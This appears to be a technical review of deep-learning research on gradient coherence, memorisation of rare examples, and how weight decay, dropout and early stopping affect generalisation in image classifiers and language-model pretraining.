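Per-example and batch coherence can differ greatly, because averaging over a batch removes most of the disagreement between examples. A per-example coherence of 0.0008 corresponds to a batch coherence of 0.07 for batches of 100 and 0.77 for batches of 4,096. The conversion formula assumes that batches are independent random draws with replacement, which is only approximately true in training. On AlexNet, which has no batch normalisation, the formula gave nearly the same results as direct measurement.

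In their main experiment, they trained one ResNet-50 on ImageNet and another on a copy with every image replaced by random pixels. They used no momentum and no explicit regulariser, and both networks fitted their training data almost perfectly. On real images, $m\alpha$ started near 1, rose to about 40 in the first few passes through the data and returned to about 1 by the end. It was around 20 while most of the learning happened. On the random pixels, it followed a similar course but usually stayed below 5.

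The peak of 40 depends on the sample size, which was 50,000 images. If coherence were the same across all 1.28 million training images, each image would help about 1,000.

In a version with random labels instead of random pixels, Chatterjee and Zielinski scaled every batch gradient to the same length. Coherence was still much higher on the real data, so a few unusually large batch gradients do not explain the difference. They also trained ResNet-50 on two sets of 500,000 ImageNet images, one of images that networks reliably learn early and one of images that they learn late. Coherence was higher on the early images, and the generalisation gap was smaller. This fits the theory, although ambiguous or wrongly labelled images could both lower coherence and widen the gap.

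### Noise images in AlexNet

In the same experiment with AlexNet, $m\alpha$ peaked at about 40 on noise images. Gradient agreement was therefore about as high as ResNet-50's peak on real images, even though AlexNet learned nothing from the noise that was useful for new images. AlexNet's peak on real images was more than twice as high and came much earlier, but a peak of 40 alone does not show whether a network was trained on real images or noise.

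Chatterjee and Zielinski reply that averaging over the whole network hides differences between layers. In the first convolutional layer, $m\alpha$ was much higher on real images than on noise, where it was about 1, meaning that each noise image pushed the layer's weights in its own direction. In the upper layers, coherence was similar for both kinds of data. They conclude that the first layer did much of the memorising and that the upper layers raised the average. The small two-layer network that memorised the "random" six-feature data showed the same pattern.

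The reply is plausible, but it makes the theory harder to test. Chatterjee and Zielinski looked at individual layers only after the overall measure had failed to separate the two cases clearly, and they had no rule for choosing in advance which layer should count. Images made of random pixels have no shared features for the first layer to learn, but a network trained on real images with random labels could memorise them in other layers. Chatterjee and Zielinski call finding a measure that accounts for the network's structure an important open problem.

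### How agreement changes over time

With a few exceptions, coherence rises and then falls during training on both real and random data. Chatterjee and Zielinski therefore attribute this pattern to optimisation, not generalisation. ResNet-50 ended with $m\alpha$ near 1 whether or not it could classify new images.

Agreement can be highest before the network has learned anything about the classes. In the first few steps on AlexNet, each example helped thousands of others, even when every image was noise. The random initial weights produced badly scaled outputs, and correcting the scale reduced the loss on every example. The test loss fell too, because confident guesses about 1,000 classes give a higher loss than assigning each class the same probability. These steps had very broad support and generalised well, but they did not help the network distinguish between classes.

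The later fall has at least two possible causes. Fitted examples may stop contributing to the gradient, as the argument for early stopping assumes, or the remaining gradients may start to point in opposite directions. Chatterjee and Zielinski illustrate the second possibility with a model $y = wx$ and the two points $(2, 3)$ and $(1, 9)$. At $w = -1$, both gradients are −10, so coherence is 1. At the best compromise, $w = 3$, the gradients are 6 and −6, so coherence is 0 even though the model fits neither point.

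In *A Study of Gradient Variance in Deep Learning*, Faghri, Duvenaud and colleagues (2020) tracked disagreement during training by measuring how much the batch gradient varies between random batches, both in absolute terms and relative to the size of the gradient. On CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, both measures grew during training, especially after the learning rate dropped. Faghri and colleagues suggest that each example's gradient becomes "more unique" as training progresses. On MNIST, both measures fell, and the absolute variance became practically zero.

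The CIFAR-10 and ImageNet results support the premise that agreement declines during training, but on MNIST agreement rose. The jumps after learning rate changes also mean that fitting is not the only cause. The argument for early stopping further requires the late steps to be large enough to matter. Coherence doesn't measure this because it is a ratio, which can be low even when the network is hardly moving. Testing the argument requires knowing how far the weights moved in weakly supported directions after agreement had fallen, which neither group recorded.

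Faghri and colleagues also looked for clusters of examples with similar gradients. If such clusters exist, taking one example from each should give a less variable batch gradient than random sampling. The method worked when they added duplicate images to the training data, and it found clusters on MNIST, but on ImageNet it did no better than random batches. The ImageNet result is consistent with the coherence measurements, because when images share less than 0.1% of their squared gradient length, removing the shared part barely reduces the variance. Faghri and colleagues also point out that clusters could still exist in some subspaces.

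### Dropout and agreement between batches

In *Dropout Reduces Underfitting*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2023) trained a small vision transformer, ViT-T, on ImageNet, once without dropout and once with a drop probability of 0.1, and measured gradient agreement in both runs. With dropout, the gradients were shorter, yet the weights moved further from their starting point, so Liu and colleagues suspected that the steps pointed in more consistent directions.

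To check, they collected a set $G$ of batch gradients at various points in training and calculated the average distance in angle between pairs of them. They also compared each batch gradient with $\hat g$, the gradient over the full training set with dropout switched off:

$$\text{direction error} = \frac{1}{|G|}\sum_{g \in G}\tfrac12\big(1 - \cos(g, \hat g)\big).$$

The direction error is 0 if every batch gradient points the same way as $\hat g$ and 0.5 if they are all at right angles to it. For about the first 1,000 steps, dropout lowered both this error and the distance between batch gradients. After that, the batch gradients were further from $\hat g$ with dropout than without it. With the standard settings, 1,000 steps is about three of the 300 passes through the data.

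They repeated the measurement with other optimisers and networks. Some of the networks used stochastic depth, a method related to dropout that skips whole blocks of layers at random. The table gives the reduction in direction error over the first 1,500 steps. The last column, calculated for this report, converts the reported totals into an average cosine with $\hat g$, assuming each step counts once.

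| Network and optimiser | Method | Reduction in error | Average cosine, without and with |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-T, AdamW | Dropout | 13.60% | 0.791, 0.820 |
| ViT-T, SGD | Dropout | 9.30% | 0.811, 0.828 |
| ViT-T, SGD with momentum | Dropout | 6.67% | 0.822, 0.834 |
| Swin-F, AdamW | Dropout | 17.41% | 0.042, 0.209 |
| Swin-F, AdamW | Stochastic depth | 18.73% | 0.042, 0.222 |
| ConvNeXt-F, AdamW | Stochastic depth | 7.62% | 0.907, 0.914 |

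The direction of the effect is consistent, but outside Swin-F the batch gradients already agreed closely and the change was small. Each batch also contains 4,096 images, and gradients averaged over that many images can agree well even when those of individual images hardly agree. If all the batch gradients have about the same length, a cosine of 0.791 implies a per-example coherence of roughly 0.0004. In a sample of 50,000, each image's gradient would then help about 20 images, much as in Chatterjee and Zielinski's ResNet-50. The same conversion gives about 25 with dropout, but is less reliable there because dropout also changes the average gradient.

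Liu and colleagues then used dropout in only one part of training. For small networks that do worse with standard dropout, they tried "early dropout", which stops after the first 50 passes. For larger networks that benefit from stochastic depth, they tried using it only after the first 50 passes. Each cell gives the training loss and the test accuracy.

| Network | Never | Throughout | Early only | Late only |
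|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-T, dropout | 3.443, 73.9% | 3.885, 67.9% | 3.394, 74.3% | – |
| Mixer-S, dropout | 3.635, 71.0% | 4.058, 67.1% | 3.591, 71.3% | – |
| Swin-F, dropout | 3.411, 74.3% | 3.717, 71.6% | 3.378, 74.7% | – |
| ViT-B, stochastic depth | 2.255, 77.0% | 2.817, 81.6% | – | 2.808, 82.3% |
| Mixer-B, stochastic depth | 2.468, 76.0% | 2.810, 78.0% | – | 2.865, 78.6% |

Early dropout lowered the final training loss and raised test accuracy. This benefit differs from the one in the damping claim, because the networks did better on new images by fitting the training images better. Dropout did not speed up training while it was on. The training loss was higher during that phase, even when Liu and colleagues measured it with dropout switched off, and fell sharply once the phase ended. They suggest that early dropout leads the network to a better minimum, but say they cannot fully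 explain it. The benefit largely disappeared with batches of 8,192, as one would expect if early dropout worked by making small batches more representative.

The results for late use are harder to reconcile with the damping claim. If stochastic depth reduced overfitting by making gradients agree, leaving it out during the phase when it improves agreement should have lowered accuracy, but accuracy rose. The protection against overfitting seems to come from the later phase, when the batch gradients are further from the full gradient. However, Liu and colleagues measured agreement only in small networks, and they found no significant benefit from late use in two other large networks. The random omissions also push batch gradients away from $\hat g$, so the later increase in error does not necessarily mean that the examples agree less.

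Gradient size cannot replace these measurements. Hahn and Choi (2018), in *Understanding Dropout as an Optimization Trick*, found that dropout made the average gradient entry about five times larger in a small network trained on MNIST, whereas Liu and colleagues found shorter gradients with dropout on ImageNet. Hahn and Choi averaged over all of training. A network without dropout soon fits MNIST, after which its gradients almost vanish, and this alone could account for much of the fivefold difference.

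### Large gradients and useful learning

The Coherent Gradients hypothesis assumes that a network learns most in the directions where the average gradient is strongest. In *Gradient Descent Happens in a Tiny Subspace*, Gur-Ari et al. (2018) found that after a short period of training, the gradient lies mostly within the few directions where the loss has the most curvature. They suggested that learning might happen mostly there too, which at first sight seems to support the hypothesis.

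*Accelerating Neural Network Training Along Sharp and Flat Directions* (2025) reports the opposite. The training loss stopped falling when training switched to steps within the steep directions only, but fell as it did under ordinary training when the steps left those directions out. Overshooting at the edge of stability would explain this, because the gradient stays large in the steep directions while successive steps mostly undo each other. Training without the steep directions often became unstable at higher learning rates, so it is not a practical replacement for ordinary training.

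*Understanding Gradient Descent through the Training Jacobian* (2024) found that training within the "bulk" made no progress. This need not conflict with the 2025 experiments, because they used the word for directions with little curvature, while the 2024 paper defines the bulk by how the trained weights depend on the initial ones.

A direction can be steep without being strongly supported, so these results do not refute the damping claim, but they do raise a problem for coherence as a measure. According to *Hessian based analysis of SGD for Deep Nets* (2019), the steepest directions are largely the ones where the per-example gradients have the largest mean square. Coherence weights each direction by the gradients' squared length along it, so directions that contribute little to learning can dominate the measure.

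A large mean square can also come from groups of examples with opposing gradients. Rosenfeld and Risteski (2023) argue in *Outliers with Opposing Signals Have an Outsized Effect on Neural Network Optimization* that such groups strongly influence training, although their gradients largely cancel in the average. The calculation below compares three directions that have the same average gradient in a dataset of 1,000 examples.

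| Gradients along the direction | Average | Coherence along it | Average after removing one supporter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 for every example | 0.1 | 1 | 0.1 |
| 10 for 505 examples, −10 for 495 | 0.1 | 0.0001 | 0.09 |
| 100 for one example, 0 for the rest | 0.1 | 0.001 | 0 |

Coherence is lowest where two large groups of examples disagree, but the gradient disappears only where it depended on a single example. Low coherence therefore does not show that few examples support a direction. A regulariser could also raise coherence by resolving the disagreement between large groups, without damping any direction that depends on one example.

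### Alignment with the weights

Newer work often replaces agreement between examples with quantities that take less computation. In *Gradient-Weight Alignment as a Train-Time Proxy for Generalization in Classification Tasks*, Hölzl, Rueckert and Kaissis (2025) score each example by the cosine between its negative gradient and the weights of the network's final layer. Gradient-weight alignment is the mean score divided by a term that grows when a few extreme examples dominate. They stop training when alignment peaks, so they need no validation set.

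Averaged over three runs, this method worked about as well as a validation set. For a vision transformer trained on CIFAR-10 with 17% wrong labels, it gave a test accuracy of 75.70%, compared with 75.23% when Hölzl and colleagues set aside 10% of the data for validation and 74.75% when they set aside 1%. For ConvNeXt on ImageNet, the 1% validation set did slightly better, at 71.60% against 71.25%. Part of any advantage over a validation set comes from training on all the images. Nearly all the negative-scoring images that the researchers inspected in the noisy dataset were mislabelled.

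Hölzl and colleagues also tested a stopping rule based on the distance between batch gradients, which is a more direct signal of disagreement, and it did worse. It stopped too early or not at all, and on ImageNet the vision transformer reached only 67.22% with it, against 73.28% with their own measure. This weakens the case for stopping when agreement falls. Their measure also covers only the final layer, while AlexNet's memorisation of noise images showed up in the first layer.

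The measure also could not easily test the damping claim for weight decay. With an L2 penalty, training converges where the average negative gradient equals $\lambda w$, which points exactly along the weights. Weight decay can therefore raise the alignment without changing how many examples support a direction.

### Fluid simulations and memorised text

Amarel, Hengartner and colleagues (2026, *Generalization vs. Memorization in Autoregressive Deep Learning*) studied networks that simulate fluid flow by predicting each state from the one before. They found that the effect of a gradient faded quickly with distance in time and was almost absent between flows with different kinds of starting conditions. The same physical laws hold at every moment, so learning about one moment should have helped more with others. Although the networks had low test errors, Amarel and colleagues conclude that they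 had learned to interpolate between similar states instead of learning the laws.

If so, good test performance needs only local agreement, which would barely show in a single average over the dataset. But part of the pattern could come from the measure, because it discounts overlap in directions that affect many outputs. On the "real" six-feature data, the same formula (with a pseudo-inverse, since the ordinary inverse does not exist) gives zero influence between training examples, even though any two of their gradients have a cosine of 0.5.

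In *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models*, Eichin, Mondorf and colleagues (2026) divided the effect of a training step on a given text into contributions from that text, the other training data and weight decay. They used Pythia, a family of language models with public checkpoints and training data. They counted a text as memorised if the model, given 32 tokens (words or parts of words) from it, reproduced the next 32 exactly. They compared 64 memorised texts, half of which occurred more than five times in the training data, with 64 control texts of similar frequencies.

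The "self alignment" measure is the cosine between the gradient of a text's loss and the update that the text causes. In the billion-parameter model, it was between 0.3 and 0.4 for frequent memorised texts, about 0.25 for rare ones and about 0.18 for the controls. It does not measure support from other examples, because under plain gradient descent with small steps it would be 1 for every text. It is below 1 here because the optimiser rescales each weight's step by that weight's gradient history.

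The other contributions are more informative about support. Updates from the rest of the training data worked against the frequent memorised texts, so the model needed repeated exposure to retain them. These updates had almost no average effect on the rare memorised texts. We would expect this if the model stores rare texts in directions that other examples hardly use, although the effect on the controls was also close to zero.

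Weight decay also worked against the frequent memorised texts throughout training, but its effect on the rare ones faded to almost nothing in the second half. In the largest models, it slightly favoured memorised text on average. This seems to be the opposite of what the damping claim predicts, since the rare texts have the least support. But weight decay pulls hardest on large weights, where many examples may counteract it, so the pull alone does not determine the net effect. Eichin and colleagues estimated weight decay's effect from simulated updates that left out momentum, and they did not compare models trained with and without weight decay.

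## Which examples lose accuracy under stronger regularisation

Researchers can also test the damping claim without measuring gradients. A training example whose features few others share can move the network only in weakly supported directions, whether its label is right or wrong. If weight decay, dropout and early stopping damp those directions, the network should lose accuracy on rare and unusual training examples first as regularisation gets stronger. Losing accuracy on these examples helps when their labels are wrong, but when the labels are right, the network may also do worse on similar test examples.

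### The long-tail argument

Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, argued that the best test accuracy can require memorising rare examples. In this model, each class is a mixture of subpopulations, such as different species of bird photographed from different angles. A few subpopulations are common and many are rare. A network may not be able to predict a subpopulation's label until it has seen an example from it.

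In a training set of $m$ examples, many subpopulations appear exactly once. Some of them make up about $1/m$ of all data, so memorising their one example helps with future cases. Others are so rare that they will hardly ever appear again. One example is not enough to tell the two kinds apart, so a learner that wants the useful ones has to memorise both. Feldman proved that

$$\text{error} \;\ge\; \text{lowest possible error} + \tau_1 \times (\text{expected number of once-seen examples not fitted}),$$

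$$\tau_1 = \frac{\mathbb{E}\big[q^2(1-q)^{m-1}\big]}{\mathbb{E}\big[q(1-q)^{m-1}\big]}.$$

$q$ is the frequency of a subpopulation, and $\tau_1$ is the average frequency of those that appear exactly once. Feldman's numerical example has 50,000 training examples and 50,000 subpopulations, with frequencies proportional to 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on. About 17% of the examples are the only one from their subpopulation, and $\tau_1$ is about $0.47/m$. With ten equally common classes, a model that only guesses on these examples gets nine tenths of them wrong. Its error is therefore about $0.9 \times 0.17 \times 0.47$, or 7 percentage points, above the lowest possible error of about 15%.

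If a mislabelled example has many correctly labelled neighbours, the network can infer the right label from them, and memorising the wrong one may do harm. If an example has no neighbours, memorising its given label is still the best policy as long as that label is the most likely one. Random label noise mostly affects examples with many neighbours, so the success of early stopping on noisy labels is weak evidence about its effect on rare examples.

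Later theory supports Feldman, although the survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025) warns that the results may not carry over to more typical datasets. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) extends the argument to test-set examples that combine several rare features.

Feldman measures the memorisation of example $i$ by how much including it in training raises the chance that the network labels it correctly:

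$$\text{mem}_i = \Pr[\text{correct on } i \mid \text{trained with } i] - \Pr[\text{correct on } i \mid \text{trained without } i].$$

This definition concerns predictions rather than parameters, so an example that counts as memorised may still help with similar test examples. Memorisation averaged over examples and training sets equals the expected generalisation gap (training accuracy minus test accuracy). Any method that narrows this gap therefore reduces average memorisation, whatever its mechanism, so a drop in memorisation measured this way cannot be separate evidence for the damping claim.

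Differential privacy limits how much any one training example can change the trained model, which is close to a strict version of what damping should achieve. Feldman cites privately trained networks with a very small gap between training and test accuracy, but they reached only 98% accuracy on MNIST and 82.7% on SVHN, a set of house-number photographs, compared with 99.2% and 92.8% for the same networks without privacy. Private training also adds random noise, which may account for part of the drop in accuracy.

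### How much accuracy depends on memorised examples

Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, estimated memorisation by training thousands of networks on random 70% subsets of the data, which avoided having to retrain a network without each example in turn. For each example, they compared the networks trained with it to those trained without it. They used the same networks to measure how much each training example affected accuracy on each test example.

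About 32% of ImageNet's training images had a memorisation score of at least 0.3. Removing all of them lowered test accuracy by about 3.4 percentage points, while removing the same number of random images lowered it by about 2.6. The memorised images were therefore slightly more useful than average, by about 0.8 points, even though they included outliers and mislabelled images.

The results for individual images support Feldman's argument more strongly. On CIFAR-100, Feldman and Zhang found 1,015 pairs in which a memorised training image clearly improved accuracy on a test image of the same class. These pairs covered 888 test images, 774 of which depended on only one training image. Training without the memorised images in these pairs reduced accuracy on the 888 test images from 72.14% to 45.38%. Overall test accuracy fell from 76.06% to 73.52%, and the 888 images accounted for almost all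 of that drop.

Some of this benefit comes from how people collected the data. The strongest pairs were almost always near-duplicates or photographs from the same series, which are common in CIFAR-100. More than 80% of the pairs had weaker effects, and these mostly showed similar objects in unrelated photographs. Removing an image is also harsher than regularising, because a regularised network can still learn something from that image.

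Feldman and Zhang concluded that any technique that limits memorisation will reduce accuracy more on under-represented subpopulations than on others. Arpit and colleagues had found that regularisers can hinder the fitting of random labels with little loss of test accuracy. Feldman and Zhang reconciled the two findings by noting that the regularised networks in that experiment still fitted the true training data almost perfectly, so they could have memorised the rare examples that matter for test accuracy.

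### Classes that weight decay does not help

In *The Effects of Regularization and Data Augmentation are Class Dependent*, Balestriero, Bottou and LeCun (2022) examined whether weight decay reduces accuracy more for some classes than others. They trained sets of 20 networks on ImageNet with different amounts of weight decay. For each of the 1,000 classes, they tested the hypothesis that weight decay raised test accuracy. The table gives the share of classes for which they could reject that hypothesis.

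| Network | At 95% confidence | At 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 30.3% | 15.3% |
| DenseNet-121 | 17.1% | 3.3% |
| ConvNeXt-tiny | 78.8% | 63.9% |

Accuracy on individual classes can change a great deal. According to *Tradeoffs for Higher Accuracy*, a news summary of the study, accuracy on both gongs and miniature poodles was around 47% with very little weight decay. With strong weight decay, it rose to 72% on gongs and fell to 22% on poodles. Balestriero and colleagues found that dropout also affected classes unevenly, but they showed this in graphs and gave no comparable figures.

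These results fit the prediction only loosely. Most ImageNet classes have similar numbers of training images, so miniature poodles are not rare, but they look very much like toy and standard poodles, which are separate classes. Recognising them may therefore depend on details that few images share. However, Balestriero and colleagues did not test whether the classes that lost accuracy had less gradient support. With ConvNeXt-tiny, weight decay did not help most classes, which we would not expect if only unusual examples suffered.

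Other methods have similarly uneven effects without damping weakly supported directions. Training on random crops lowered ResNet-50's accuracy on barn spiders from 68% to 46%. Balestriero and colleagues explain that a crop can remove the details that identify some classes but not others. *Understanding the detrimental class-level effects of data augmentation* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2023) also describes losses of up to 20% on single ImageNet classes. Balestriero and colleagues also cite evidence that pruning, which removes weights from a trained network, hurts under-represented features most. Pruning after training cannot change the earlier gradient steps.

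### Easy and Hard ImageNet

Class size is a poor measure of support, because a common class can contain unusual images. Chatterjee and Zielinski avoided this problem by grouping images according to whether a network learned them early (Easy ImageNet) or late (Hard ImageNet).

They used the sets to test the idea that networks simply try simple rules before complicated ones, and the result counted against it. The network trained on hard images scored only 17% on the easy test images, compared with 71% for a network trained on easy images. If the idea were right, easy images should lie far from the boundaries between classes and hard images close to them, so a network that had learned the boundaries from hard images should classify easy images correctly.

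Easy images therefore seem to share features that a model does not learn from the hard images. Together with the lower coherence of the hard set, this supports the view that difficulty depends on what an image has in common with others. However, wrong labels in the hard set could also have lowered the 17% figure. Difficulty also depends on more than the dataset. Chatterjee and Zielinski cite experiments in which specially chosen starting weights made easy examples much harder to learn.

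If hard images are hard because they share few features with other images, the damping claim predicts that regularisation will reduce accuracy most on them. Taking the median of micro-batch gradients had this effect, but Chatterjee and Zielinski did not vary weight decay or dropout when training on the easy and hard sets.

### Rare words and rare classes

Researchers can measure rarity more directly in text, by counting how often each token appears. In *The Fair Language Model Paradox*, Pinto, Galanti and Balestriero (2024) trained language models with 270 million to 3 billion parameters on film reviews, using different amounts of weight decay. They measured the average training loss and a version in which each distinct token counts equally, however rare it is.

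| Weight decay | Average training loss | Loss with equal weight per token |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.051 | 0.066 |
| 0.1 | 0.052 | 0.070 |
| 0.5 | 0.056 | 0.090 |
| 1.0 | 0.068 | 0.163 |

From no weight decay to the strongest setting, the average loss rose by a third, but it more than doubled when every distinct token was given equal weight. The loss rose most on tokens that appeared one to three times and hardly changed on those that appeared tens of thousands of times, as the damping claim predicts for fitting. Accuracy averaged over distinct tokens fell only from 98.80% to 98.71%, so the models mostly gave rare tokens a lower probability but still predicted them correctly. These results are from training data, so they do not show whether predictions on new text got worse.

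Pinto and colleagues also analysed a simplified model with two layers of adjustable values, both under an L2 penalty. In its best solution, the model completely ignores tokens that appear fewer times than a threshold, and more weight decay raises the threshold. The linear calculations had no such threshold because they had only one layer. If a prediction depends on a product $z = uw$, the smallest possible value of $u^2 + w^2$ is $2|z|$, so an L2 penalty on the two weights acts as an L1 penalty on their product. Suppose that a feature alone determines the label, 1, in a fraction $q$ of the examples. With squared loss and the penalty $\frac{\lambda}{2}(u^2+w^2)$, the best solution is

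$$z = \max\!\left(0,\; 1 - \frac{\lambda}{q}\right).$$

At $\lambda = 0.001$, the model learns 90% of a feature found in 1% of examples and nothing of one found in 0.1%. Depth can therefore give weight decay the threshold that Chatterjee and Zielinski's "background force" requires. This result holds at the minimum of the penalised loss, but the language models used AdamW, which does not minimise that loss.

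Image classifiers provide evidence on the other side. In *Long-Tailed Recognition via Weight Balancing*, Alshammari, Wang and colleagues (2022) used a version of CIFAR-100 in which the most common class has 100 times as many training images as the rarest. Tuning weight decay alone raised accuracy averaged over classes from 38.3% to 46.1%. They explain that common classes otherwise develop much larger weights in the final layer, so the network predicts them too often. Weight decay reduces this imbalance because it shrinks large weights the most.

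Hasegawa and Sato (2023), in *Exploring Weight Balancing on Long-Tailed Recognition Problem*, attribute part of the benefit to features that separate the classes more clearly. They attribute another part to combining weight decay with a loss that gives rare classes more weight, which shifts the network's scores towards those classes. These findings are compatible with the language-model result because a network can fit its rare training examples less closely and still recognise new examples of rare classes better.

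### Minority groups

Fairness research often measures accuracy on the worst-performing group, such as blond men in CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs. Networks can fit every group perfectly in training and still do badly on new members of the rarest one. *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (2019) examined how an L2 penalty strong enough to prevent a perfect fit affects worst-group accuracy. With this penalty, ordinary training reached 37.8% accuracy on CelebA's worst group, while group DRO, which concentrates on whichever group has the highest loss, reached 86.7%. On Waterbirds, a set of bird photographs with misleading backgrounds, the figures were 21.3% and 84.6%.

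A likely reason is that the penalty prevents the network from memorising the minority images. Ordinary training can then leave them unfitted with little increase in the average loss, while group DRO forces the network to find features that work for the whole group. A stronger penalty did not help on MultiNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs.

*FairDropout* (2025) is harder to reconcile with the simple prediction. It trains a network so that certain units do the memorising, then drops those units at test time. On CelebA, accuracy on the worst group was about 45% with the memorising units and about 80% without them, so memorisation harmed the rare group. This does not contradict Feldman's argument, which concerns examples that don't share features with others, because a small group can still contain many images with features in common. In *Elastic Representation* (2025), accuracy on CelebA's minority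 groups similarly rose as penalties on the network's features got stronger.

In *Rank2Replace* (2026), the effect of weight decay on group DRO's worst-group accuracy depended on the learning rate. Raising weight decay from 0 to 0.1 increased accuracy from 53.39% to 58.21% at a learning rate of 0.0001, but lowered it from 58.29% to 49.25% at 0.001. *STaR-DRO* (2026), whose method also gives more weight to difficult groups, as group DRO does, reports that stronger weight decay often works better when there are more groups with fewer examples each.

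*What You See is What You Get* (2022) provides the closest evidence on early stopping. On CelebA, the gap between training and test accuracy on the worst group grew with more training steps, a weaker L2 penalty or weaker privacy. But the gap can shrink because the model fits the minority images less well, and test accuracy on that group fluctuated widely between epochs.

### A comparison at equal training loss

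As with the median of micro-batches, lower accuracy on rare examples would not specifically support the damping claim, because stopping early may cause it too. Pinto and colleagues found that models learn rare tokens more slowly even without weight decay. A model trained without weight decay but stopped at an average loss of 0.056 would therefore also have fitted rare tokens worst, though they did not report that comparison.

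A small calculation illustrates the comparison. Suppose each training example has exactly one feature, which determines its label, and every label is 1. Five features each appear in 10% of the examples, 30 features each appear in 1%, and 200 features each appear in 0.1%. The settings below all give a training loss of 0.026, measured without penalties or dropout. The entries show how much of the label the model fits.

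| Method | Feature in 10% | Feature in 1% | Feature in 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early stopping, $\eta t = 668$ | 100% | 100% | 49% |
| Weight decay, one layer, $\lambda = 0.001$ | 99% | 91% | 50% |
| Weight decay, two layers, $\lambda = 0.00051$ | 99% | 95% | 49% |
| Input dropout, $p = 0.23$ | 77% | 77% | 77% |

In the linear calculation, weight decay and early stopping both leave the rarest features about half fitted when compared at the same loss. Dropout reduces the fit of all features equally, so restricting the fit does not always hurt rare examples first. If dropout in a deep network reduced accuracy on rare examples more than early stopping did at the same loss, something outside the linear calculation would have to explain it.

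Feldman and Zhang's published memorisation scores for CIFAR-100 and ImageNet make such an experiment possible. An experimenter could group the training images by score, train networks with and without each regulariser, and compare the groups at equal training loss. A regulariser that damps selectively would leave a higher loss on the highly memorised images than early stopping does. To test the rest of the prediction, the experimenter could mislabel some images that have no close neighbours. Damping should affect these as much as correctly labelled images with equally little support. Accuracy on the test images that depend on a single training image would show whether the regulariser also reduces accuracy on new data.

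## Observations from language-model training

Pretraining is the long first phase in which a language model learns to predict the next token. Developers have so much text that the model trains on most passages only once or a few times, whereas image classifiers usually train on the same images many times. In a single pass, every batch is new, so the training loss is already a loss on unseen text, and memorisation has little chance to open a gap between training and test loss. Yet weight decay is standard in pretraining. If it helped only by damping weakly supported directions and so narrowing that gap, it should help little there.

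Pretraining studies vary the regulariser at a realistic scale, but they rarely record the gradients of individual texts, with exceptions such as the work of Eichin and colleagues. They therefore test the damping claim's prediction about the gap better than they test its proposed mechanism.

### Weight decay and the gap in a single pass

Han and colleagues trained Llama-2 models with 0.5, 1 and 4 billion parameters and OLMo-2 1B models with about 1.5 billion, all for one pass over their data. Weight decay ranged from 0 to 10 in the two smaller Llama-2 models and from 0 to 1 in the others. Most runs used 20 tokens per parameter, a common estimate of the best ratio for a fixed amount of computation, but one group of OLMo-2 models used 140.

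For the OLMo-2 models trained at 20 tokens per parameter, the gap between the finished model's validation loss and its average loss on its training text fell steadily as weight decay rose from 0 to 1, as the damping claim predicts. The paper plots this gap but gives no figures for it. Validation loss, however, was lowest at a weight decay of 0.6. Between 0.6 and 1, validation loss rose while the gap kept shrinking, so the training loss must have risen by more than the gap fell.

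Validation loss was lowest with a weight decay of 0.5 for the two smaller Llama-2 models and 1 for the largest. At 140 tokens per parameter, the best value was 0.1, which gave a validation loss of 2.609, compared with 2.621 at 0.3 and 2.706 at 1. A developer who chose weight decay by the size of the gap would probably have set it too high in the long runs.

Han and colleagues fine-tuned the models on further data, including six sets of reasoning problems, and some models with a worse validation loss did better afterwards. On the reasoning problems, the best models from the shorter runs had a pretraining weight decay of 1, and the best from the longer runs had 0.3. In the shorter OLMo-2 runs, the weight decay that gave the best results after fine-tuning also gave the smallest gap. Han and colleagues suggest that less overfitting is one reason for the better results, but they describe the evidence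 for this and their other explanations as correlational.

One of those other explanations concerns attention, the part of a language model that relates each token to earlier ones. Attention scores depend on a product of two weight matrices. An L2 penalty on both matrices acts like a nuclear norm penalty on their product, just as an L2 penalty on two single weights acts like an L1 penalty on their product. This could give weight decay the threshold it lacks in a one-layer model. At a weight decay of 1, the number of the product's singular values needed to make up 95% of their total fell by about half. At the default of 0.1, however, the product used nearly all its directions, so any threshold had little effect. A small singular value also shows only that the model makes little use of a direction, not that few examples support it.

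### The optimisation account

D'Angelo and colleagues argue that weight decay improves single-pass training without acting as a regulariser. They trained GPT-2 models with 124 million parameters on web text and found a generalisation gap close to zero even without weight decay, so closing the gap could not improve validation loss much. Weight decay of 0.1 or 0.3 nevertheless lowered the final training loss, which in a single pass also indicates better predictions on new text.

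D'Angelo and colleagues explain the effect of weight decay by the higher effective learning rate that comes with it. For AdamW they use $\eta/\|w\|$ as the effective rate, instead of the $\eta/\|w\|^2$ used for plain gradient descent, because the size of Adam's steps hardly depends on the size of the gradient. To test the explanation, they trained models without weight decay but raised the learning rate so that the effective rate matched that of the runs with weight decay. The loss then followed the same curve as in those runs throughout training.

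They explain the shape of that curve with a bound from linear least squares. After $t$ steps at learning rate $\eta$, the excess risk is at most of the order of

$$(1-\eta\mu)^t\,\|w_0-w^*\|^2 + \eta\,\sigma^2,$$

where $w_0$ is the starting point, $w^*$ the best solution, $\mu$ the smallest curvature and $\sigma^2$ the variance of the gradient noise. A higher rate shrinks the distance from the solution faster but adds noise, which fades only when the rate falls at the end. Models with weight decay accordingly have a higher loss for much of training and overtake the others late.

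The matched runs are strong evidence against direct damping as the source of the lower loss, because raising the learning rate doesn't pull any weight towards zero. They are weaker evidence about the gap that Han and colleagues measured, since two runs with the same loss on new batches could still differ in their loss on old ones.

The match also held only with 32-bit numbers. In bfloat16, a 16-bit format common in language-model training, the runs without weight decay diverged partway through. In a separate test with longer passages and a learning rate of 0.001, all three bfloat16 runs without weight decay diverged, while those with it stayed stable. Stability is therefore a practical reason to use weight decay, separate from any effect on generalisation.

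### Weights as a moving average

Wang and Aitchison (2024), in *How to set AdamW's weight decay as you scale model and dataset size*, offer another way to understand the same update rule. The AdamW step can be rearranged as

$$w_{t+1} = (1-\eta\lambda)\,w_t + \eta\lambda\left(-\frac{1}{\lambda}\,\frac{\hat m_t}{\sqrt{\hat v_t}+\epsilon}\right),$$

which is an exponential moving average of past updates, each scaled by $1/\lambda$. Recent updates count most. After $1/(\eta\lambda)$ steps, the direct contribution of an update has shrunk to about 37% of its original size, so this number of steps is the average's timescale.

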